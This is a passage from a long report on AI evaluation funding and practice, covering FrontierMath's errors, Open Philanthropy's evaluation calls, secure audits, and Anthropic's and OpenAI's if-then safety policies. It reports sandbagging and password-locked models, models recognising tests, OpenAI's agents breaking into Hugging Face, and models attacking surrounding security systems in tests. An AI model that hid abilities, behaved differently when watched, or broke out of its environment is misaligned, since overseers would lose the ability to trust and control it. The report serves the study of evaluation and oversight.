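The two differences point in opposite directions, and Epoch found neither statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also did well on the held-back part of Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems the model solved in two runs came from that part. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's models had not memorised Tier 4. The check can't show whether access helped OpenAI choose better training methods, since those would improve its scores on both sets.

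### From 13% to 98%, and the errors in between

Tier 4 lasted little more than a year. All the models in the table are OpenAI's.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Corrected |

The 31% is from January 2026, when The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gave the previous record as 19%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the 98% in September, which is consistent with 40 correct answers out of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that within days Astra solved the last problem that had defeated every model, and that Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated (量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026).

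Part of this jump comes from corrections to the benchmark. When Epoch released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

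Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven. If the official answers to all 19 were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original version. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was therefore a better result than it seemed, and the 60-point difference between it and Astra was partly due to the errors rather than to greater mathematical ability.

The errors may also have misled Epoch about the limits of AI. In October 2025 it calculated that various models had together solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, and that they would not get past 70% even with many more attempts. Epoch later corrected or removed 43% of those problems. The errors probably account for some of the apparent limit, although it is partly a coincidence that the share left unchanged was also 57%, because models can solve some problems that contain errors.

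Expert mathematicians had vetted every problem, so other difficult benchmarks may contain similar errors. Few people can check a problem that takes a specialist days, and a wrong official answer looks just like a failure by the model. Epoch at least published the correction and kept the old scores available. Its list of paid work includes a FrontierMath data audit for OpenAI in 2026, so OpenAI, which owned the benchmark, seems to have paid for at least some of the checking.

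Epoch has moved on to problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 open questions from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. The benchmark has no answer key that could contain errors, and no company can have the solutions in advance. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four AI systems solved none.

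### From Epoch to Mechanize

In April 2025, three months after his apology, Besiroglu left Epoch with two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, to found Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI agents practise jobs and are rewarded for doing them well. Its stated aim is to automate the whole economy. Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot, was one of its investors.

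Critics saw this as the outcome they had feared. Oliver Habryka, who had given Cotra's 2023 plan only qualified support, wrote that the launch nearly confirmed that Epoch's research fed directly into work on more capable AI. Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch from its budget for reducing the risks of advanced AI, and three people whose careers it had helped build now wanted to hasten full automation. Besiroglu replied that automating all labour would make the world vastly richer, and that people could live on investments and government payments even if their wages fell.

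Epoch says that it is neutral, that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and that it chooses projects to improve public understanding, even though some of those projects may speed AI up. This position is reasonable for a research organisation but not for its main donor, which is worried about AI's risks. A funder that wants data everyone will trust has to accept staff who don't share its worries, some of whom will leave to build AI.

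The grants' effect on Mechanize is hard to judge. Its founders could have learned similar skills at an AI company, and others were already turning benchmarks into training environments. But at Epoch they had spent several years deciding which abilities matter and how to measure them, and building a training environment takes much the same skill.

A rule against building better agents, like the one in the funder's 2023 call, could not have prevented this, because such a rule covers only what grantees do with the money, not what they do afterwards. The episode did not deter the funder either. Epoch dates an $8.5 million grant, its largest until then, to the month Mechanize launched.

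### Data that everyone can use

People who disagree about AI use Epoch's data. The Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency have cited it, and so has *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving says Epoch's reports often supply figures for the funder's estimates of when powerful AI will arrive. Abi Olvera, who works on AI policy in Washington, told Epoch that it was "highly trusted by all camps." Epoch chose which testimonials to publish.

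AI developers and investors use Epoch's work. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind says his company applies the method behind the Capabilities Index to its unreleased models, and that the results support many kinds of decisions. The large investment firms Sequoia and Bridgewater have paid for Epoch's research or advice. Some of this probably helps AI advance faster, as Cotra expected good measurement to do in general.

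However, a regulator can read Epoch's data-centre figures on the same day as an investor. FrontierMath was different because OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, and its competitors and the public did not. If Coefficient Giving wants the work it funds to inform everyone, it could pay the full cost of Epoch's benchmarks so that no AI company owns the questions. The October 2026 grant is more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025.

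## The 2025 call for better evaluations

By 5 February 2025 Open Philanthropy had opened a second call for proposals on evaluation. The funder wanted harder tests, partly because o3 had made a sudden jump on FrontierMath. It offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million, up from a maximum of $3 million in 2023, and again let anyone apply. Catherine Brewer wrote most of the text of the call with Alex Lawsen, and Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn commented on a draft.

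### What the funder thought was wrong

Sixteen AI companies had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy liked if-then commitments because people who disagree about AI's future can accept them. Someone who expects progress to stall loses little by agreeing to a precaution that applies only if progress continues. But these commitments rely on good tests, and Open Philanthropy didn't think evaluation was ready to support them.

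Open Philanthropy saw three problems with AI evaluations. Existing benchmarks were too easy, or too far removed from catastrophic risks, to show that a model was dangerous. Researchers also knew too little about why models got their scores to predict how future models would perform. And outside evaluators had poor access to models, which was likely to get worse as companies tightened security.

Open Philanthropy's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum drew a hostile comment from Søren, who called AI companies' safety frameworks "safety-washing" and thought nobody could draw useful conclusions from tests like Cybench. The post's author replied that AI companies were not the main audience for the results and that, in the long term, voluntary frameworks should not govern decisions about releasing models. The author defended Cybench as an imperfect proxy that still provided some evidence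 about risk, but said tests would have to be harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them.

This reply is a partial concession. The call's leading example of why evaluations matter was a promise made by developers. If those promises are only a stopgap, the case for better tests depends more on governments using them.

### From office work to catastrophe

After asking in 2023 for tests of consequential work, from bookkeeping to hacking, Open Philanthropy asked in 2025 for tests of abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe.

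| | 2023 benchmark call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Work with large economic effects or serious risks | Abilities needed for a global catastrophe |
| Hardest tasks | At least a few hours for a typical expert | Ideally days for a world-class expert |
| Scores that rise smoothly | One of three main criteria | A bonus |
| Other eligible work | None | Evaluation science and outside access |

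The new priorities were AI research, strategy in unfamiliar and hostile environments, cyberattack, and abilities that could undermine human oversight, including scheming and persuasion. Work like Apollo's had been ineligible in 2023, but Open Philanthropy now cited tests of scheming as a useful model.

Open Philanthropy wanted cyberattack benchmarks that covered an attack from start to finish. It also wanted them to relate scores to what particular kinds of attacker could do, to show whether an agent was closer to an amateur or a state's hacking team. It preferred such benchmarks to general programming tests, which measure only a precursor to cyberattack ability.

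The list of priorities left out biology, although the largest grant under the 2023 call had gone to a biology benchmark. Applicants could still propose a biology benchmark if they could show that the ability it tested was necessary for a catastrophe. The funder treated AI research as an early indicator for other sciences, since it expected AI systems to become good at AI research first. Experiments in AI give quick results and need little physical work. AI research is therefore useful as an early warning, but it is a poor substitute for a biology test because physical work was a large part of what novices found difficult in the laboratory trial.

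Very hard benchmarks can also fail to show gradual progress, because agents may score zero for years if every task takes a world-class expert several days. Open Philanthropy suggested giving credit for subtasks to distinguish between weaker models, while reserving high scores for agents that could work out the steps themselves.

### Ruling a risk out and ruling it in

In an essay that Open Philanthropy cited, Luca Righetti argued that existing tests could rule risks out but not in: a model that failed one almost certainly couldn't cause the harm, but a model that passed might not be able to either.

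Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could carry out a serious cyberattack alone. She can ask it to spot a common flaw in a short program, which any capable attacker should be able to do, or to break into a realistic copy of a company's network, avoid detection and steal a file. The pass rates below are invented, and the last two rows follow from Bayes' rule.

| | Spot a common flaw | Attack a realistic network |
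|---|---|---|
| Chance that a dangerous model passes | 98% | 50% |
| Chance that a harmless model passes | 60% | 1% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous if it passes | 15% | 85% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous if it fails | 0.6% | 5% |

She needs both tests because failing the easy one nearly rules out the danger, while passing the hard one is strong evidence of it. Passing the easy test is only weak evidence of danger, and failing the hard test only halves her estimate, since half of all dangerous models would also fail it.

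Even the easy test works only if she elicits the model's best performance. If poor elicitation meant that a dangerous model passed only 70% of the time, a failure would leave her estimate at almost 8%. Open Philanthropy also quoted the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which warned that models can be unsafe even when current evaluations find no danger. That view is more pessimistic than Righetti's, and more accurate when elicitation is poor.

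Open Philanthropy acknowledged that harder tasks alone would probably not establish that a model poses a risk. It also wanted determined attempts to find the upper limit of a model's ability, further tests after release, and help from specialists in each danger, and it warned that even these might not be enough. Tests that closely resemble a disaster are also risky to run.

### How much can better elicitation add?

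Testers can raise a model's performance by improving the agent program or the instructions, or by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small set of examples). Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much each method helps and which improvements should prompt evaluators to retest a released model.

The early evidence on whether better agent programs improve performance was mixed. One study cited in the call found that fine-tuning raised GPT-4's performance by 26 percentage points, while better agent programs made no statistically significant difference. METR found that changing the agent program helped significantly with o1-preview.

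Knowing how quickly the gains shrink would help testers estimate a model's limit. Suppose a model starts at 20%, and three weeks of work raise its score to 40%, then 50%, then 55%. Each gain is half the previous one, so the testers could estimate that the score will level off near 60%. If each week had added ten points instead, they would have no idea where the limit was when their money ran out.

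### Can a cheap test predict an expensive one?

If two abilities almost always rise together, evaluators can start with the one that costs less to test. For example, if no model scoring below 40% on a programming test had ever completed an expensive simulated attack, they could run the simulation only on models that score at least 40%.

Open Philanthropy cited research that found three underlying factors accounted for language models' scores on many benchmarks. Each factor grew by roughly the same amount whenever training compute increased by a fixed multiple, such as tenfold. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to check whether this held for the next generation of models, and to include the effects of better elicitation and of using more compute when running the models.

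A pattern like this can stop holding when developers change how they train models. Researchers also disagree about whether some abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale. Some apparent jumps may come from pass-or-fail scoring, as in the accounting example. A real jump would be much more worrying, because cheap tests might not detect it in advance.

### When are scores misleading?

Benchmark scores can be too high because a model saw the answers in training. Open Philanthropy suggested writing new versions of leading benchmarks, with fresh questions of the same kind. If a model scores 80% on the old questions and 60% on equally difficult new ones, it has probably memorised some of the answers.

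*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for, so a model can improve on the test without gaining the ability it is meant to measure. The paper also warns that incidental failures can make scores too low, such as the welcome message that agents could not close in TheAgentCompany. It introduces CRUX, a project to run regular "open-world" evaluations, which are less conventionally structured than benchmarks and easy for critics to dismiss as unscientific. This approach resembles Open Philanthropy's suggestion that researchers track new abilities as they appear in real use.

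A model can also score low because of sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than it could, either by its own choice or because someone trained it to. Open Philanthropy cited experiments with "password-locked" models, which researchers had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning could efficiently restore the ability without the password. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning would recover abilities that a capable model was deliberately hiding.

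Open Philanthropy was also interested in bounties for anyone who could beat the score a company had reported for its own model. If an outsider with a small budget raised a model's score on a hacking test from the company's reported 30% to 50%, that would show the company's elicitation was poor. This check is inexpensive, but it is only possible once outsiders have access to the model.

### How certain is a score?

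Open Philanthropy recommended *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper on applying ordinary statistics to AI tests. Suppose a benchmark's designers draw 50 tasks at random from a much larger set, and model A solves 24 of them while model B solves 32. The formula used for the ten-task benchmarks gives A's 48% score a standard error of 7.1 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

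| | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48% | 34% to 62% |
| Model B | 64% | 51% to 77% |
| B's lead, treating the scores as independent | 16 points | −3 to 35 points |
| B's lead, comparing the models task by task | 16 points | 4 to 28 points |

The first estimate of B's lead doesn't rule out that A is better. But both models attempted the same tasks, so the testers can compare them on each one. Suppose both solved 23 tasks, only B solved nine, only A solved one, and neither solved the other 17. Most of the uncertainty in the separate scores comes from how hard the 50 tasks happened to be, which affects both models. Comparing the models task by task removes that uncertainty and gives fairly good evidence that B is better at this kind of task.

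Testers can do this without extra work if they publish results for each task. The intervals account only for chance in which tasks the designers sampled, not for memorised answers, poor elicitation or tasks that measure the wrong skill, any of which could matter more.

### What outside evaluators lack

Besides time, outside evaluators often lack the kind of access they need. An ordinary customer can only send a model text and read its reply. Open Philanthropy wanted research on which tests need more than this:

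- a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests;
- permission to fine-tune the model, to look for hidden abilities;
- the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or its internal calculations;
- the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which would allow almost any test.

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, so companies have good reason to guard the weights closely. Open Philanthropy expected stronger security to make outside testing harder just as that testing became more important. Models that a company uses only internally are even harder for outsiders to test, because they have no public version.

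Evaluators may also need to know how the company trained the model. Some developers make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. An auditor who knows nothing about the training can't easily judge such an argument. Open Philanthropy asked for research on the minimum information an auditor would need, and it was also interested in legal protection for outside testers.

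### Auditing a model without exposing it

The company wants to protect its weights and the evaluator its questions. A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer, can keep both secret. Each side sends in encrypted material and approves the program that will run. The enclave decrypts the material internally, runs the test and releases only the agreed results, along with a signed record of which program ran.

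OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, first tried this with staff from the UK's institute and Anthropic. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the test, which used a set of biology questions and an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. Later, AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute used unreleased questions to test a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined calls these the world's first double-blind evaluations of this kind.

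This is progress, but the test ran on Google's cloud service, so the evaluators had to trust the enclave to keep their secrets from Google. Secrecy can also make an evaluation worse. Testers who see only the agreed results will find it harder to notice a bug or improve the model's instructions. Apollo's work on scheming also depended on reading the model's reasoning.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The company first publishes a digital fingerprint of its weights, which doesn't reveal them. When the model answers a question, the company produces a proof that a model with that fingerprint gave the answer. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights.

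The drawback is that producing a proof takes more than 1,000 times as much work as running the model, according to *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026*, a researcher's note on a talk in May 2026. The researcher reported a tenfold improvement, demonstrated on GPT-2, a tiny model by today's standards. If proofs multiplied the cost of testing Gemini 2.5 Pro on TheAgentCompany by 1,000, it would rise from about $700 to $700,000. The tenfold improvement would reduce that to $70,000.

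Random checks could make proofs practical for some purposes. Suppose a company says that all its customers use the model that evaluators tested, but 1% of answers come from a different one. An auditor who demands proofs for 300 randomly chosen answers has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one answer from the other model. The company would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones the auditor would pick.

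Neither method shows that the test was good, and both are harder to apply when an agent uses websites or other outside tools. They are most useful for confirming that the company ran an agreed test on an agreed model.

### What the call paid for

Little is public about the call's results. Two grants totaling $5.3 million are linked to the call in their records. The table also includes two grants for secure audits that may not have come from it.

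| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Call named in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley (Dawn Song) | $3,390,000 | Benchmark of complete cyberattacks | 2025 evaluation call |
| Stanford University (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | $1,922,145 | More robust ways to measure capabilities | 2025 evaluation call |
| OpenMined | $10,943,400 | Secure enclaves for testing leading models | None |
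| University of Illinois (Daniel Kang) | $615,000 | Zero-knowledge proofs for outside evaluations | AI governance call |

The Berkeley grant is larger than any known grant from the 2023 benchmark call. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* dates it to June 2025 and lists a three-year term, so the project may not finish until 2028. Cybench went from difficult to saturated in about half that time, so Song's team will need tasks well beyond what agents can do today.

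Hashimoto, who also received money under the 2023 call, is working on measurements that depend less on things like style, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks*. A judge might, for instance, prefer a polished answer to an equally correct plain one. Neither record lists a finished benchmark or paper.

The funder spent more on access outside the call than it is known to have spent through it. Good Ventures describes the OpenMined grant, about twice the size of the other two combined, as a follow-up to support from September 2023. Good Ventures' *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits* dates Kang's grant to February 2025, and Longterm Wiki's copy of the record links it to the AI governance call. NIST, the US standards agency, is now working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers' and data owners'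 secrets.

Open Philanthropy never published a full list of grants for either call, so there may be more from the 2025 one. It did announce a total when it closed the 2023 call, but not for the 2025 call.

### How proposals reach the funder now

Open Philanthropy originally set a deadline of 1 April 2025. On 14 April it confirmed that it was no longer accepting applications. It gave no reason, but the call probably ended roughly as planned. A larger call for technical AI safety research closed on 15 April. Coefficient Giving's website lists that call's budget as roughly $40 million over five months.

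Open Philanthropy directed later evaluation proposals to its AI governance call, which covered model evaluations, third-party audits and if-then commitments. Applicants had to show how their project would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and new grantees typically received $200,000 to $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy had hoped to keep the application form open indefinitely, but closed it on 25 January 2026.

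Coefficient Giving said its staff would spend more time finding and filling important gaps themselves, and less on that call. It still expected its spending on AI governance to grow in 2026 and would probably open more calls in this area, but it had not decided when. It advised existing grantees to contact the person who handled their last grant. Founders of new evaluation groups may fit Project Tailwind, the call for new AI safety initiatives that it launched in September.

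Having staff look for projects instead of running an open call makes sense if the most important projects are ones that nobody has proposed. An open call also takes up staff time, which is a drawback when the organisation is more short of people to assess grants than of money to give. But staff tend to start with people they know, so a good evaluator outside those circles now has a harder time getting noticed.

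## From measurement to action: testing the funder's argument

Open Philanthropy paid for tests in the hope that someone would act on the results. In its 2023 benchmark call, Open Philanthropy hoped that better tests would bring researchers closer together, so that policymakers could base safety and security requirements on a scientific consensus. The 2025 call put more weight on if-then commitments. Together, the two calls imply an argument with four steps:

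1. Tests can measure abilities that are dangerous or would transform the economy.
2. Good measurements bring experts closer together.
3. Agreement produces rules tied to capabilities.
4. Developers and governments obey the rules.

If each of the four steps independently had a 70% chance of holding, the whole argument would have only a 24% chance (0.7⁴). But if-then commitments can bypass part of the argument, because people can accept such rules before they agree about the future.

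### Measuring dangerous ability

Hacking tests offer the best evidence that a test can establish a danger as well as rule one out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that before release, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than OpenAI's previous model, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed.

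Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It found new flaws and combined them into working attacks, including one that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

This is close to what the funder sought in its 2025 call, but a fixed benchmark contributed little to it. The model could have achieved its perfect score partly from memory, but it could not have memorised a flaw that was still unknown. OpenAI also ran the tests on its own model.

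Biology is much harder to test, because nobody can let a model's user finish the job. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, described the ideal experiment in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Determined people with no relevant training would try to make and release a weapon with a model's help, and researchers would compare them with a group that had no model. Since this is out of the question, testers use substitutes:

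- People can attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of making a weapon.
- A human expert can play the part of a future model and advise people over Slack. This reveals where they need help, and testers can turn the conversations into automatic tests.
- A model can answer questions about biology or chemistry, which is the cheapest and most common method.

Substitute tests that are easier to run bear less resemblance to the danger itself. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. The company can therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but these tests can't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, especially because stronger models were available by the time the trial finished.

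Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone". In the earlier example of two hacking tests, a model that passed the easy one had a 15% chance of being dangerous. A cautious company might add safeguards at 15%, but a government that wants to be 80% sure before it restricts an industry would do nothing. Only a pass on the hard test would lead both to act. Almost all of the many tests in biology are the easy kind.

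### Agreement among experts

Anthropic had hoped to persuade governments and competitors to take precautions too, by showing them evidence that a model had crossed one of its capability thresholds. It now says that this mostly did not work, because its own uncertainty made its case weak. Similarly, months of argument in the forecasting projects barely changed people's estimates of the risk.

Part of the difficulty is that experts' answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. The 2025 call on Coefficient Giving's website cites a 2023 survey of machine learning experts. Their median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2048, but for every occupation the date was 2120. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see which benchmark result would reconcile two forecasts 72 years apart.

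Søren, the commenter who called the companies' frameworks "safety-washing", thought the whole disagreement was performative. The person who wrote Open Philanthropy's announcement replied that many sceptics are sincere. The long hours sceptics spent on the eight-week forecasting debate support this reply.

Accidents seem to have changed more minds than benchmark scores have. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and President Trump supported the idea. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) traces this to an essay by Dario Amodei, who called for slower development after researchers had left Anthropic and warned of existential threats. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which was direct evidence of risk that didn't depend on whether a benchmark measures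 what it is meant to.

This agreement is also narrow. People can support outside inspection while disagreeing about how likely a catastrophe is.

### How if-then commitments arose

Companies began to write rules tied to capabilities before Open Philanthropy opened its first call. The news site Transformer credits METR, Paul Christiano, Karnofsky and the British government, among others, with pioneering them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls developing the idea with METR in 2023. He wanted to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build a shared understanding of the risks. He says a long voluntary pause in AI development was never a main goal.

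Karnofsky's Carnegie paper gives a full example. If a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, then the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop people from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

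Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The three differed in how firmly they tied a precaution to a finding:

- Anthropic defined a series of safety levels, modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and promised to pause if it could not meet the next level in time.
- OpenAI rated models from "low" to "critical", taking safeguards into account. It would release only models rated "medium" or below, and continue to develop only those rated "high" or below.
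- Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities but chose the precautions case by case.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's.

So rules did appear, but not because tests had brought experts together. For the most part, the rules created demand for tests, because companies had made promises that depended on testing. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call cited the tests in an appendix to Anthropic's policy as an example of work it would fund.

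### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic first had to act on its policy in May 2025, when it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. It introduced stricter safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers.

Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to trick without such a policy. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. He is unsure whether this particular goal deserved so much effort. He also worries that the policy drew attention to the theft of model weights and away from ordinary security improvements.

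The next level would have been far more burdensome. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. The policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves by then. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version without the pledge to pause. It explained that test results were too uncertain to make a strong public case, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the later requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

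The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Protection against state-backed theft is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also promised to publish nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The report needs outside review only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has redacted a significant amount of the published version.

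Critics focused on trust. The old policy had an escape clause for cases where competitors were less careful, but one commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote of being told by Anthropic employees to treat the policy as an explicit commitment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz devoted the first part of his response, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, to whether Anthropic had broken its promises. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he argues that people should judge a change on its merits, because a rigid promise about a fast-moving technology can force a company to do things that don't improve safety.

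Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer honesty to a promise that nobody will keep. They also point out that the old policy gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly precautions. Any if-then commitment has this weakness if the company that must take the precautions also decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

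The episode damages the funder's argument. Anthropic kept its promise while the burden was moderate and removed it before the burden became severe, partly because evaluation science was too weak to persuade anyone else to share it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July.

### OpenAI and the first "Critical" model

OpenAI's experience with Astra is the strongest case of a developer acting on a measurement. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry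 out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitors to read Astra's reasoning and alert staff to risky actions. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's advanced hacking abilities.

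Less than four weeks passed between the warning and the release. That is quick for a model at the highest danger level, although OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February. Its evidence that the new ones worked is encouraging but incomplete:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests designed to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
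| Attacked the surrounding security systems when given very hard tasks | 56% | 0% |

At a refusal rate of 91.5%, someone who made five independent attempts would have a 36% chance (1 − 0.915⁵) of getting past the model at least once. OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, such as classifiers and bans. The second test imitates the Hugging Face incident, and a model that recognises the imitation may behave better than it otherwise would.

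The Critical rating was only one cause of the delays. OpenAI had already paused some of its advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident. It also held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, while it raised its standards for the environments in which such models train.

OpenAI's rule had also changed. Under the 2023 framework, it would have released Astra only if safeguards brought the rating down to medium or below. In 2026 it required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI judged its own safeguards under both rules, but the older one at least set a specific risk rating as the threshold.

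Anthropic acted on Mythos Preview's hacking ability although its policy set no threshold for it. A developer may act on a worrying measurement because it fears the consequences or the publicity, even if no formal rule requires it to.

### Evaluations as a safety strategy

Nate Soares warned in 2023 that evaluations could give people a false sense of security, and some of the sharpest criticism since then has come from evaluators. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst dangers could arise while a company uses a model internally, long before outsiders see it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Models also increasingly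 recognise when they are being tested.

These are serious objections to most of what Open Philanthropy funded through its calls for benchmark proposals. Anyone can run a benchmark on a finished model, so the testing is cheap and independent, but it cannot show that a company ignored a warning during training.

Karnofsky makes a different concession. When METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, it suggested that a company facing reckless competitors might carry on, as long as it admitted that its models posed immediate catastrophic risks. He now thinks that, in suggesting this, METR overestimated how well tests would inform the world. He still defends the policies because he doesn't believe safety is all-or-nothing and thinks modest improvements in safeguards are worth having.

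The reply to Søren similarly defended benchmarks as one input into a larger judgement. That is a fair reason to run the tests but a weaker reason to build a strategy around them, because a company that treats a test as one input among many can always give more weight to the other inputs.

Evaluators have mainly responded by asking for much more access. They now want to inspect the company that makes a model as well as test the model itself.

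### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei made his promise on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the company they assess.

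METR is a more independent choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's, and also named SecureBio as an evaluator. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* gives the terms. Six METR employees have desks at the company and can use its internal tools, but they can't see customers' data, privileged conversations with lawyers or, in most cases, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can remove only passages in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

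Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get large teams of examiners and have been examined for decades. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He still prefers the arrangement to having none.

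OpenAI has gone less far. That autumn it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, METR and the AI research company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

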